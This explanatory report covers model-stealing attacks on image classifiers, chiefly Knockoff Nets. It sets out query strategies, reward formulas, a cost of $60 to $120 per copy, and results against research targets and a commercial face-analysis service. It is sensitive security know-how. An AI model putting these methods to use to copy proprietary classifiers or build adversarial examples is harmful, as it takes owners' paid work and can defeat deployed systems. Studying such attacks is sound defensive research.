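# Knockoff Nets and Later Attacks That Copy Image Classifiers Using Surrogate Data

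## What it means to copy an image classifier through its predictions

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as ten kinds of object or two hundred species of bird. Companies often keep these programs on their own servers and sell access, so a customer uploads an image and gets back a prediction without seeing the program. Model extraction, or model stealing, is the attempt to rebuild a classifier by using this access. The attacker sends images and trains a new classifier on those images and the predictions returned for them, until it behaves much like the original.

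The classifier under attack is the *target model*, and the copy is the *substitute model*. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, a survey of the field (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), lists other names for both: "victim", "secret" or "mentor" model for the target, and "knockoff", "copycat" or "clone" for the substitute.

### From an image to a prediction

A computer holds a colour image as a grid of numbers, three to a pixel. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer combines its inputs using learned numbers, the weights, and then applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces one raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the $K$ logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that sum to 1:

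$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and ship become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, here cat.

Training sets the weights. The owner collects images with known classes and adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the cross-entropy loss,

$$H(y, p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_k \log p_k,$$

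where $y$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. The loss is near zero when the network gives the correct class a probability near 1. Nothing in the formula requires $y$ to consist of a single 1 and zeros, however. It can be any set of probabilities, including the output of another network, and this is what makes copying by training possible.

### What the service returns, and what its owner hides

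A customer who can send queries to a trained model and obtain its predictions has what NIST, the United States standards agency, calls *query access*. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes five levels of detail in a prediction: the top class alone, the top class with its score, the top few classes with their scores, the scores of all classes, and the logits. A *hard label* names only the most likely class, while a *soft label* gives a probability for every class. In the example above, the hard label is "cat", and the soft label also shows that the model gave dog a much higher probability than ship.

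Soft labels were once the norm. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) reviewed five machine-learning services and found that four returned confidence values along with the class. Two of the services let a model's owner charge other users for predictions, and Google's minimum price was $0.50 per 1,000 queries. Because queries can cost money and services limit their rate, attacks have a *query budget*, the maximum number of images the attacker may send to the target.

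Building a good classifier requires many images, people to label them, and repeated tuning and training. Labeling is especially expensive for medical images. If a customer can copy the classifier for less than it cost to build, the owner loses the fees that were meant to pay for the work. The law may offer little help afterwards. According to *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025), machine-learning models are protected as trade secrets, and they lose that protection once they leak. An attacker can also use a copy against the original. With the copy's weights, the attacker can search freely for adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but the model misclassifies them, and then try these on the original.

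In each attack, the attacker picks images, sends up to $B$ of them to the target, where $B$ is the query budget, and pairs each with the target's prediction. The attacker then trains the substitute on these pairs, called the *transfer set*. The images may be *surrogate data*, which are real pictures from a source other than the target's training distribution.

The attacker copies the target's behaviour, not its weights. Jagielski and colleagues explain why queries cannot recover the exact weights. In the most common type of network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves every output unchanged. The attacker therefore cannot distinguish two such networks, no matter how many queries they send.

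### Accuracy and agreement

Success therefore has to be a matter of comparing predictions on test images. Let $f(x)$ be the class that the target predicts for image $x$, $\hat f(x)$ the class that the substitute predicts, and $y$ the true class. Over $N$ test images,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(\hat f(x_i) = y_i\big), \qquad \text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(\hat f(x_i) = f(x_i)\big),$$

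where $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. Accuracy compares the substitute with the truth; agreement, which many papers call fidelity, compares it with the target, mistakes included. Dividing the substitute's accuracy by the target's gives the *relative accuracy*, written as a multiple such as 0.81×.

A made-up example with ten test images shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose one attacker has trained substitute A and another has trained substitute B for the same target.

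| Image | True class | Target | Substitute A | Substitute B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | cat | cat |
| 2 | cat | dog | dog | cat |
| 3 | cat | cat | cat | cat |
| 4 | dog | dog | dog | dog |
| 5 | dog | dog | cat | dog |
| 6 | dog | dog | dog | dog |
| 7 | ship | ship | ship | ship |
| 8 | ship | ship | ship | ship |
| 9 | ship | truck | truck | ship |
| 10 | truck | truck | truck | ship |
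| **Accuracy** | | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| **Agreement with target** | | | 90% | 70% |
| **Relative accuracy** | | | 0.88× | 1.13× |

Substitute A repeats both of the target's mistakes (images 2 and 9) and adds one of its own. Substitute B is more accurate than A but matches the target less closely. Tramèr and colleagues noted that a copy may predict the true labels better than its target and still match it poorly. An attacker who wants a free classifier would prefer B, while one preparing adversarial examples would have more use for A, because examples that work on a close replica are more likely to work on the original.

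Accuracy and agreement are related, though. If the target is right on a share $a$ of the images and the substitute on a share $b$, agreement must lie between $a + b - 1$ and $1 - |a - b|$. Substitute A is at the top of its range and B is at the bottom of its own. The range is narrow when the target is nearly always right, because matching the target is then almost the same as being correct. This fits the results of Jagielski and colleagues, whose target was 95.75% accurate on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. A substitute trained on 250 of the target's answers had 53.35% accuracy and 53.61% agreement, and one trained on 4,000 had 86.51% and 87.37%. Either measure is therefore a fair guide to the other when the target is strong, but not when it is weak.

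It is also unrealistic to expect a copy to agree with the original on every image. In another experiment, on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained a substitute on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the images. The resulting models agreed with one another on about 93.4% of test images, at a test accuracy of about 90%. Some disagreement between copy and original therefore comes from randomness in training, which no choice of queries would remove. The highest achievable agreement will differ from one task to another.

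### CIFAR-10, ImageNet and ResNet

CIFAR-10, created by Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, consists of 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The ten equal-sized classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The classes do not overlap, and Krizhevsky notes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset* that neither automobile nor truck includes pickup trucks.

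ImageNet is a far larger collection of photographs, arranged by the nouns in an English dictionary database. In work on model extraction, the name usually means the training set of a 2012 competition, ILSVRC-2012, which has 1,281,167 images in 1,000 classes and is usually rounded to 1.2 million images. The pictures came from web search engines, and paid online workers voted on whether each one showed the intended object (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*).

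ResNet, short for residual network, is a family of image classifiers introduced by He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. Its distinguishing feature is the shortcut connection, which adds the input $x$ of a small group of layers to their output $F(x)$, giving $F(x) + x$, so the layers only need to learn a correction to $x$. On ImageNet, shortcuts cut the error of a 34-layer network from 28.54% to 25.03%. Without them, the 34-layer network did worse than an 18-layer one. The numbers in ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 are their layer counts.

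### Knowledge distillation

Training one network on another's outputs is older than these attacks. It began as a way for owners to turn a large, slow model into a small, fast one that behaves the same way. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) called their method for doing this "distillation" in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. The large model is now usually called the teacher and the small one the student. They argued for training the student on the teacher's probabilities, and not just its chosen class, because the probabilities of the wrong classes also carry information. For example, a picture of a BMW has only a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but a far larger one than of being mistaken for a carrot. A student trained on those proportions learns something about how the teacher generalises.

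Since the small probabilities are often too close to zero to affect training, Hinton and colleagues divide every logit by a temperature $T$ before applying the softmax. At $T = 4$ the earlier logits of 2, 1 and 0 give 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25 in place of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Write $p^{(T)}$ for the teacher's probabilities at temperature $T$, $q^{(T)}$ for the student's, and $y$ for the true label. The student then minimises a weighted sum of two cross-entropies:

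$$L_{\text{distil}} = \lambda_1 H\big(y, q^{(1)}\big) + \lambda_2 H\big(p^{(T)}, q^{(T)}\big)$$

The first term rewards the right answer, and the second rewards matching the teacher. Hinton and colleagues got the best results when they gave the first term a much lower weight. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images, their large network made 67 errors and a small network trained in the ordinary way made 146. The small network made 74 errors when it was trained to match the large one at a temperature of 20.

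They then removed every image of the digit 3 from the student's training data. The student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. After they adjusted one learned number, using the test set to choose its value, it recognised 98.6% of them. It had learned about threes from the probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits. This suggests that, in model extraction, the substitute can learn about a class from query images that don't belong to it.

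A copier lacks two things that a distiller normally has: the images on which the owner trained the model, and their true labels. Without true labels the first term of the loss drops out. Without the original images, the copier must compute the second on whatever images are to hand. What remains is

$$L_{\text{copy}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} H\big(p(x_i), q(x_i)\big),$$

where $p(x_i)$ is the target's answer to query $x_i$ and $q(x_i)$ the substitute's probabilities for the same image. If the service returns only hard labels, $p(x_i)$ shrinks to a single 1 and zeros. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Knockoff Nets*, add that the copier also lacks the teacher's logits. That matters less than it may seem, at least when the service returns every probability in full: raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to 1 has the same effect as dividing the logits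 by $T$, and Jagielski and colleagues trained substitutes in just this way. The missing images are the serious handicap.

### Extraction before 2018

Two earlier attacks had got round that handicap, each at a price. Tramèr and colleagues treated extraction as algebra. A logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, computes the probability of a class from $d$ input features as $p = 1/(1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)})$, with $d$ weights $w$ and one constant $\beta$. Rearranged, each answer from the service is a linear equation,

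$$w \cdot x + \beta = \ln\frac{p}{1 - p},$$

and $d + 1$ independent queries are enough to solve for all the unknowns. The inputs can be random, so no training data are necessary. Across their datasets the attack took 41 queries on average and recovered a model that matched the target on every input they tested.

The same idea worked on small neural networks, though less well. For a network with one hidden layer of 20 units and 2,225 unknown parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the target on 99.96% of held-out data. But the copier must know the target's model type, build a substitute of the same type, and have precise confidence values. With class labels alone, Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries. Their networks were also far smaller than an image classifier with dozens of layers.

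Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, made do with hard labels and did not need to know the target's architecture. Their attacker starts from a small seed set of images of the right kind, has the target label them, and trains a first substitute $F$. For each image $x$ the attacker then works out which small change to the pixels would most affect the substitute's score for the label that the target gave, and makes a new image by taking a step of size $\lambda$ in that direction:

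$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda \cdot \operatorname{sgn}\big(J_F(x)[\text{label}]\big)$$

Here $J_F(x)[\text{label}]$ is the list of derivatives of that score with respect to each pixel, and $\operatorname{sgn}$ keeps only their signs. The target labels the new images, and the attacker retrains the substitute on the enlarged set. Each repetition of this cycle doubles the set. Substitutes trained on images of random noise had failed to learn.

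Papernot and colleagues trained two substitutes for an MNIST classifier, hosted by the company MetaMind, with a reported accuracy of 94.97%. The first substitute, built from a seed set of 150 MNIST test images, reached 81.20% accuracy. The second, built from 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad and expanded to 6,400 queries, reached 67.00%. Both are poor copies, but they served the researchers' aim of crafting adversarial examples. The MetaMind classifier misclassified 84.24% of the examples crafted on the first substitute and 78.72% of those crafted on the second.

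Tramèr's attacker had to know the kind of model being copied, and Papernot's needed at least a few images of the subject the target classifies. *Knockoff Nets* dropped both requirements. Its attacker used ordinary photographs, chosen without regard to the target's task, to try to make a copy good enough to compete with the original.

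## Knockoff Nets: the original attack and its results

Orekondy and colleagues posted their preprint in December 2018 and presented a revised version the next year at CVPR, a computer-vision conference. They describe the attack as a game between the owner of a classifier and an attacker who wants to build one that does the same job.

### What the attacker knows

The target returns a soft label for every image the attacker sends. Orekondy and colleagues assume that the attacker knows almost nothing else about the target. Its architecture, its training settings, and the images the owner used to train and test it are all secret. The attacker also does not know what the classes mean. The attacker may see that output 17 is high for a certain photograph without knowing that output 17 stands for a species of sparrow. The attacker can still copy the target, because the substitute only has to make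 its own output 17 high for the same photograph.

The attacker has a large collection of photographs, a budget of $B$ queries, and a network pretrained on ImageNet. Pretraining helps considerably because the network's early layers already detect edges, textures and parts of objects, so the attacker only has to adapt it to a new set of classes. Soft labels also help, but the attack still worked, with some loss of accuracy, when the target returned less detailed outputs.

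The attacker mainly wants to achieve high accuracy on the owner's test images, and secondarily to do so with few queries. Orekondy and colleagues report accuracy and relative accuracy but not agreement.

### Choosing a pool and sampling it at random

The attacker first chooses a pool, the fixed collection of images that all the queries come from. The pools in the experiments included ImageNet and a set of about 550,000 photographs from OpenImages, a labelled collection gathered from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Orekondy and colleagues call these two pools the *open world* because any overlap between their classes and the target's is coincidental.

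The researchers also built a *closed world* pool called $D^2$, short for "dataset of datasets". It combines ImageNet and OpenImages with the training images of all four classifiers they attacked, for a total of 2.2 million images in 2,129 classes. The pool therefore includes the target's own training images, but the attacker does not know which they are. For reference, the researchers also queried each target with only its own training images, which is ordinary distillation without the true labels.

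The simplest way to use a pool is the *random strategy*. The attacker draws images at random, without repeats, until the query budget runs out, and the target's outputs don't affect which images are chosen. This can waste queries on irrelevant images, such as the many ImageNet photos of dogs when the target is a bird classifier.

### The adaptive strategy

The *adaptive strategy* tries to reduce this waste by using the answers so far to decide what to send next. It also needs a label for every image in the pool. ImageNet and OpenImages come with labels, and the method doesn't assume that these labels are related to the target's classes. The attacker learns by trial which labels lead to useful queries, then draws more images with those labels.

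Because a pool can have thousands of labels, Orekondy and colleagues arranged them in a tree, with a single root, "entity", at the top and the individual labels at the bottom. For ImageNet, they built the middle layer by running the images through a pretrained ResNet, averaging the features for each label, and grouping the 1,000 averages into 30 clusters. OpenImages has its own hierarchy. In $D^2$, the middle layer records which dataset each image came from.

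To choose a query, the attacker walks down the tree from the root. Each node $c$ has a number $u_t(c)$, its potential at step $t$, and at every branching the attacker picks one of the children with probability

$$\pi_t(c) = \frac{e^{u_t(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{u_t(c')}},$$

where the sum runs over $c$ and its siblings. This is the softmax function again, applied to potentials instead of logits. At the start, the potentials make every label at the bottom equally likely. On reaching a label, the attacker takes images that carry it, four at a time in these experiments, and sends them to the target. The answers determine a reward $r_t$, which is high if the queries seem useful.

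The attacker then adjusts the potentials at each branching along the path, using a standard method from reinforcement learning called the gradient bandit algorithm. If $c_t$ is the child that the attacker picked, the update is

$$u_{t+1}(c_t) = u_t(c_t) + \alpha\,(r_t - \bar r_t)\,\big(1 - \pi_t(c_t)\big)$$

$$u_{t+1}(c) = u_t(c) - \alpha\,(r_t - \bar r_t)\,\pi_t(c) \quad \text{for each sibling } c \neq c_t.$$

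Here $\bar r_t$ is the average reward over the last 25 steps. The step size $\alpha$ is 1 divided by the number of times the attacker has picked the node, so the adjustments shrink as that number grows. A reward above the recent average makes the attacker more likely to pick the chosen node again and less likely to pick its siblings. A reward below the average does the opposite.

Both published versions contain misprints here. The preprint by Orekondy and colleagues leaves out the exponential in the denominator of the softmax. The CVPR version restores it, but both versions have a plus sign in the second update equation where the standard form has a minus. The minus follows from the softmax. To raise the expected reward, the algorithm moves each potential in proportion to the derivative

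$$\frac{\partial \log \pi_t(c_t)}{\partial u_t(c)} = \mathbb{1}(c = c_t) - \pi_t(c),$$

which equals $1 - \pi_t(c_t)$ for the chosen node and $-\pi_t(c)$ for every other.

To illustrate the update, suppose the tree's root has three children, "animal", "vehicle" and "building", each with two labels below it. The labels under "animal" are "bird" and "dog". All potentials are 0, so each of the six labels has probability 1/6, or about 0.167. The attacker draws "bird" for the first time, so $\alpha = 1$, and gets a reward of 0.8, which is 0.3 above the recent average of 0.5.

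At the upper branching, the potential of "animal" rises by $0.3 \times 2/3 = 0.2$, and those of "vehicle" and "building" fall by $0.3 \times 1/3 = 0.1$. The softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.403, 0.299 and 0.299. At the lower branching, "bird" rises by $0.3 \times 1/2 = 0.15$ and "dog" falls by the same amount, giving 0.574 and 0.426. Multiplying along each path gives the new chance of drawing each label:

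| Label | Before | After, with the tree | After, without a tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| bird | 0.167 | 0.231 | 0.213 |
| dog | 0.167 | 0.171 | 0.157 |
| each of the other four | 0.167 | 0.149 | 0.157 |

The attacker has not tried "dog", but it has become slightly more likely because it shares a parent with "bird" in the tree. Without the tree, the update would have treated "dog" like any vehicle or building. The tree helps when there are 2,129 labels and the attacker can try each only a few times. In Orekondy and colleagues' closed-world test on the bird classifier, the strategy reached 50% accuracy with half as many queries when it used the tree.

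With the misprinted sign, "bird" and "dog" in the same example would both rise by 0.15, so their probabilities would stay at one half each. An attacker following the printed equation would learn nothing about which child to prefer at any node with exactly two children. The error does less harm when a node has many children, because each $\pi_t(c)$ is small.

### The three rewards

What counts as a useful query is a matter of judgement, and Orekondy and colleagues tried three definitions. Write $p_k(x_t)$ for the target's probability for class $k$ on query $x_t$, $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ for its highest and second-highest probabilities, $\bar p_k$ for the average of its recent answers for class $k$, and $q(x_t)$ for the substitute's probabilities on the same image. The rewards are

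$$R_{\text{certainty}} = p_{(1)}(x_t) - p_{(2)}(x_t)$$

$$R_{\text{diversity}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(0,\; p_k(x_t) - \bar p_k\big)$$

$$R_{\text{loss}} = H\big(p(x_t), q(x_t)\big).$$

The certainty reward favours images on which the target is confident, on the theory that a classifier is most confident about images like those it was trained on. Used alone, it could lead the attacker to draw the same label repeatedly. The diversity reward counters this by favouring answers that differ from recent ones. The loss reward favours images on which the substitute does not yet match the target, so the attacker must train a substitute while still querying the target.

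Suppose a target with three classes returns 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for an image. Its recent outputs average 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the substitute returns 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 for the same image. The certainty reward is $0.7 - 0.2 = 0.5$. The diversity reward is 0.4, because only the first class is above its recent average. The loss reward is 1.15. When the researchers combined rewards, they rescaled each to between 0 and 1 and subtracted its recent average, so that none would dominate the sum.

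### Training the substitute

Once the transfer set is complete, the attacker trains the substitute to minimise $L_{\text{copy}}$, the cross-entropy loss given earlier. As the preprint by Orekondy and colleagues notes, this is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$H(p, q) = H(p, p) + D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q).$$

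The first term on the right depends only on the target, so training the substitute cannot change it. In the three-class example, that term is 0.80 and the divergence is 0.35, for a total of 1.15. The divergence reaches zero when the substitute returns exactly the same probabilities as the target.

The substitute starts from ImageNet weights and trains on the transfer set for 100 epochs. With the adaptive strategy, the attacker discards the network trained during querying and trains a new one on the finished transfer set. All reported accuracies come from this final training, and the researchers used the same settings for every target.

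### Four targets

Orekondy and colleagues trained four classifiers to attack, each on a public dataset:

| Target | Task | Classes | Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | everyday objects | 256 | 23,300 | 6,400 | 78.8% |
| CUBS200 | bird species | 200 | 6,000 | 5,800 | 76.5% |
| Indoor67 | indoor scenes | 67 | 14,300 | 1,300 | 74.9% |
| Diabetic5 | stages of diabetic eye disease | 5 | 34,100 | 1,000 | 58.1% |

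The tasks differ a lot in difficulty and in how closely their images resemble ordinary photos. Caltech256 covers objects such as ladders and backpacks, which are common in any large photo collection. The bird species are hard even for expert bird-watchers to tell apart. Diabetic5 contains retinal scans graded from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced stage), and neither open-world pool has a class for them.

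All four targets were ResNet-34 networks initialised with ImageNet weights, as were the substitutes in the main experiments. This favours the attack somewhat, because the attacker in the problem statement would not know to match the target's architecture and starting weights. However, copying also worked between different architectures.

### Results with random queries

The table gives the substitutes' accuracy, with relative accuracy in brackets. Every attack on the open-world and closed-world pools used 60,000 queries.

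| Target | Target's own training images | ImageNet, random | ImageNet, adaptive | OpenImages, random | OpenImages, adaptive | $D^2$, random | $D^2$, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 82.6% (1.05×) | 75.4% (0.96×) | 76.2% (0.97×) | 73.6% (0.93×) | 74.2% (0.94×) | 76.6% (0.97×) | 82.7% (1.05×) |
| CUBS200 | 70.3% (0.92×) | 68.0% (0.89×) | 69.7% (0.91×) | 65.6% (0.86×) | 70.1% (0.92×) | 68.3% (0.89×) | 74.7% (0.98×) |
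| Indoor67 | 74.4% (0.99×) | 66.5% (0.89×) | 69.9% (0.93×) | 69.9% (0.93×) | 70.2% (0.94×) | 68.3% (0.91×) | 76.3% (1.02×) |
| Diabetic5 | 54.3% (0.93×) | 47.7% (0.82×) | 44.6% (0.77×) | 47.0% (0.81×) | 47.7% (0.82×) | 48.9% (0.84×) | 48.3% (0.83×) |

The main finding is that substitutes trained on photographs chosen without regard to the task reached 0.81× to 0.96× the target's accuracy (the random columns for ImageNet and OpenImages). Switching between the two sets changed relative accuracy by at most 0.04×, so Orekondy and colleagues conclude that any large and varied set of images will do.

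Adding the target's training images to the pool made little difference to the accuracy of copies trained on random samples. The bird copy reached 68.3% with $D^2$, compared with 68.0% with ImageNet alone. This is expected, because the bird classifier's 6,000 training images make up less than 0.3% of $D^2$, so a random sample of 60,000 contains only about 160 of them.

Many of the test images belonged to classes that had never appeared in the transfer set. Orekondy and colleagues report that the substitute recognised 92% of the test images of the cartoon character Homer Simpson, one of Caltech256's classes, without having trained on a single picture of him. It had trained on other images to which the target assigned a high probability of "Homer Simpson". For one of these, the target assigned 0.81 to Homer Simpson and 0.07 to refrigerator. Such pairs of images and predictions make no sense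 to a person, but they carry information about the features the target associates with that class. Hinton and colleagues had seen the same effect with the digit 3.

Homer Simpson is a favourable example, however. Orekondy and colleagues report performance above 70% over all the unseen classes of Caltech256 and Indoor67, presumably meaning 70% of the target's accuracy. The open-world copies of Indoor67 reached at most 70.2% accuracy on all classes together, and the copies did better on seen classes than on unseen ones.

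Relative accuracy also makes the Diabetic5 results look better than they are. The test set has 200 images of each of the five stages, so guessing gives 20% accuracy, which is already 34% of the target's 58.1%. The copy trained on random OpenImages images reached 47.0%, or 81% of the target's accuracy. But it beat guessing by only 27 points, which is 71% of the target's 38-point margin. For the other targets, guessing is right at most 1.5% of the time, so this correction hardly changes the results.

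These accuracies also put only loose limits on how often a copy agrees with its target. By the bounds given earlier, a copy with 75.4% accuracy could agree with a target with 78.8% accuracy on between 54% and 97% of the test images.

Sixty thousand queries is ten times the number of images used to train the bird classifier, and nearly twice the number used for Diabetic5. The attacker still saves money, because there is no need to pay bird experts or eye doctors for labels. At the $1 to $2 per 1,000 queries that Orekondy and colleagues quote for commercial image services, 60,000 labels cost between $60 and $120.

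### What the adaptive strategy added

In the closed world, the adaptive strategy brought large gains on three of the four targets: 6.1 points on Caltech256, 6.4 on CUBS200 and 8.0 on Indoor67. It also needed only 10,000 queries to bring the copy of the CUBS200 bird classifier to the accuracy that random sampling reached with 60,000.

The reason is that the certainty reward in effect led the attack to the target's original training data. Orekondy and colleagues followed the attack on the bird classifier over time and found that for the first 2,000 steps it mostly drew images from the target's training set. At four images a step, that is enough to use up all 6,000. The attack then moved on to related pictures from other datasets, such as ostriches and jaguars. The final copy scored 74.7%, compared with 70.3% for one trained on the target's answers to the training images alone, so the later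 queries seem to have helped as well.

An attacker can benefit in this way only if the pool contains at least some such images. When the researchers kept only a tenth of the overlapping images in the pool, accuracy on Caltech256 fell by at most 3%. An attacker with no overlapping images is in the open world, where the gains were much smaller. They ranged from 0.3 to 4.5 points on Caltech256, CUBS200 and Indoor67, and averaged 1.9. The largest gain came from the bird classifier with OpenImages, where the adaptive strategy also reached 57% accuracy 1.5 times as quickly as random sampling.

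Even these modest gains are uncertain. Orekondy and colleagues report one accuracy per setting, without measuring how much it varies between runs. Indoor67 has only 1,300 test images, so an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 1.3 points from the sampling of test images alone, and a gain of 0.3 points is too small to distinguish from chance. Orekondy and colleagues also used the combination of rewards that had performed best in each world, which was certainty alone in the closed world and all three rewards in the open world. A real attacker could not use the owner's test set to make that choice.

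Orekondy and colleagues later released their code with notes that give some idea of how much the results vary. In the notes, the copies trained on randomly chosen ImageNet images reach accuracies of 76.0% on Caltech256, 67.7% on CUBS200, 68.2% on Indoor67 and 43.6% on Diabetic5. The researchers warn of minor differences because they had reorganised the code and updated its software library. The first two figures are within a percentage point of the published ones. Accuracy on Indoor67 rose by 1.7 points, half the published gain from the adaptive strategy with the same image pool, and accuracy on Diabetic5 fell by 4.1 points. The notes don't include accuracies for the adaptive copies.

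### Why it failed on Diabetic5

The adaptive strategy did not reliably improve accuracy on the eye-disease classifier. Orekondy and colleagues write that it improved accuracy "consistently" across targets, but in their table it scored 0.6 points below random sampling with $D^2$, 3.1 points below with ImageNet, and 0.7 points above with OpenImages. Because the published result and the rerun differ by 4.1 points, these differences are not firm evidence that the strategy does harm, but they do rule out a large benefit.

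The researchers' explanation is that this target was confident about every image. The certainty reward works only if the target is more confident about relevant images than irrelevant ones. If the target answers confidently for both a photograph of a toaster and a scan of a retina, the reward gives the attacker no reason to prefer the scan.

The labels that the attack came to select most often fit this explanation. Orekondy and colleagues show that, with ImageNet as the pool, the top labels for the bird classifier were goldfinch, house finch, junco and indigo bunting, and those for the indoor-scene classifier included library, pool table and bookcase. For Diabetic5, they were carbonara, manhole cover, electric fan and typewriter keyboard. ImageNet has no retinal scans, but $D^2$ contains more than 34,000. Even with that pool, the top labels for Diabetic5 included snails, fire hydrants and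 porcupines, and none of the top 30 was a stage of eye disease.

### Which reward did the work

To separate the effects of the three rewards, Orekondy and colleagues repeated the attacks with certainty alone, with certainty and diversity, with all three, and with no reward, which amounts to random sampling. They also tested rewarding the attacker for images on which the target was unsure, the reverse of the certainty reward.

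In the closed world, the certainty reward alone gave the best results on Caltech256, CUBS200 and Indoor67. Adding the diversity and loss rewards made the copies slightly worse. Both push the attacker to explore, which diverts queries from the best images when those are in the pool and certainty already identifies them. The loss reward also partly works against certainty, because the cross-entropy includes the term $H(p, p)$, which is high when the target's own prediction is uncertain.

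In the open world, no combination of rewards improved more than marginally on random sampling. The bird classifier showed the largest improvement, with all three rewards together, while Diabetic5 showed little or no improvement with any reward. Exploration also spread the attacker's queries over more labels, including some only loosely related to the target's task.

The uncertainty reward performed poorly, which contradicts the usual advice in active learning, where a researcher picks images for a person to label. The advice is to choose the images the model is least sure about, because they tend to lie close to the boundary between two classes and their labels show where the boundary is. But the advice applies when all the images belong to the task. In a pool of general photographs, the images that leave a bird classifier unsure are mostly ones without birds, and rewarding uncertainty leads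 the attacker to choose them.

In the open world, most of the success came from random sampling, the simplest part of the method. In a short summary of the work, Orekondy and colleagues say they were surprised to find it a "highly competitive baseline".

### A commercial face-analysis service

The four targets were the researchers' own models, so Orekondy and colleagues also tested the attack on a commercial service. The service, which they do not name, takes a photograph and returns attributes of each face in it, with confidence values.

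This attacker knew more than the one in the problem statement, because the service's answers included the attribute names and so revealed what the outputs meant. The images had to contain faces, since the service returns nothing for a picture without one. The researchers used two pools of face images. One was CelebA, a public set of about 220,000 images, and the other was a set of 98,000 faces they cropped from OpenImages photographs. They sampled at random because neither pool had suitable labels for the adaptive strategy.

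Knockoff Nets had no access to the images the company uses to test its service, so it built a test set for each pool. It used the service's own answers for about 5,000 images, checked by hand, as the true labels.

The substitutes reached 0.76× to 0.82× the service's accuracy on these two test sets. Those trained on the OpenImages faces did best, with 0.82× on both. The researchers attributed this to the greater variety of the pictures. A ResNet-101, with about three times as many layers, did no better than a ResNet-34. The queries cost about $30.

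The result shows that a working product can be copied cheaply to a fair standard, but it cannot be compared directly with the results on the four research classifiers. The true labels began as the service's own answers and were then checked by hand, so the test measures something between accuracy and agreement with the service. Hand-checking would catch clear errors, but a checker who sees the service's answer first may well accept it when the attribute is a matter of opinion. The queries were also all images of faces, so the result applies to copying with images from the right domain and gives little evidence of how well arbitrary photographs would have worked.

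### The one test on CIFAR-10

Orekondy and colleagues used CIFAR-10 only in a small experiment, which tested how much the attack depends on ImageNet weights. It appears in the supplement to the CVPR version but not in the preprint. The target was a ResNet-18 trained from random weights. They drew queries at random from a pool of images, either CIFAR-100, a companion dataset whose 100 classes do not overlap with CIFAR-10's, or TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. In half of the runs, the substitute was also a ResNet-18 trained from random weights. In the other half, they first trained the substitute to classify the pool's images by their own labels.

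After 50,000 queries, a substitute trained from random weights was 46.5% accurate, and a pretrained one was 78.9% accurate. It is unclear which pool produced these figures, because the queries are described as coming from the target's own training distribution, which was not one of the two pools. The target's accuracy appears only as a line on a graph, so the substitutes' relative accuracy can't be calculated exactly. Any other CIFAR-10 figure for Knockoff Nets comes from a later run of the attack.

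## What counts as surrogate data and how much its content matters

Orekondy and colleagues concluded from their results that any large, varied set of images makes a good pool. Researchers have since tried pools ranging from unused images in the target's own dataset to random noise, and the resulting copies have varied from nearly perfect to useless. Terms such as "unrelated" and "out-of-distribution" give little indication of which of these pools an attacker had.

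### Four kinds of query data

In their 2025 review of 47 papers on copying image classifiers, Oliynyk and colleagues sort attacks by the images the attacker holds. *Original data* come from the same distribution as the target classifier's training images. *Problem-domain data* show the same kind of subject but come from a different distribution. *Non-problem-domain data* match neither the subject nor the distribution. In a *data-free* attack, the attacker trains the substitute model without any real images.

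For a bird classifier, original data would be more photographs from the collection its owner used. Tourists' snapshots of birds would be problem-domain data, and photographs of furniture, food and streets would be non-problem-domain data. This report uses "surrogate data" to mean both problem-domain and non-problem-domain data.

Oliynyk and colleagues argue that two attacks are comparable only if both attackers have the same kind of data, receive the same kind of output, and know the same amount about the target's architecture. Few attacks are comparable by this standard, and even the most common combination (non-problem-domain images, hard labels and a substitute with a different architecture) appears in at most 11 papers. Problem-domain data are the least studied, although Oliynyk and colleagues think they may be the most realistic choice for images. That seems right, since an attacker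 who wants to copy a bird classifier can find pictures of birds.

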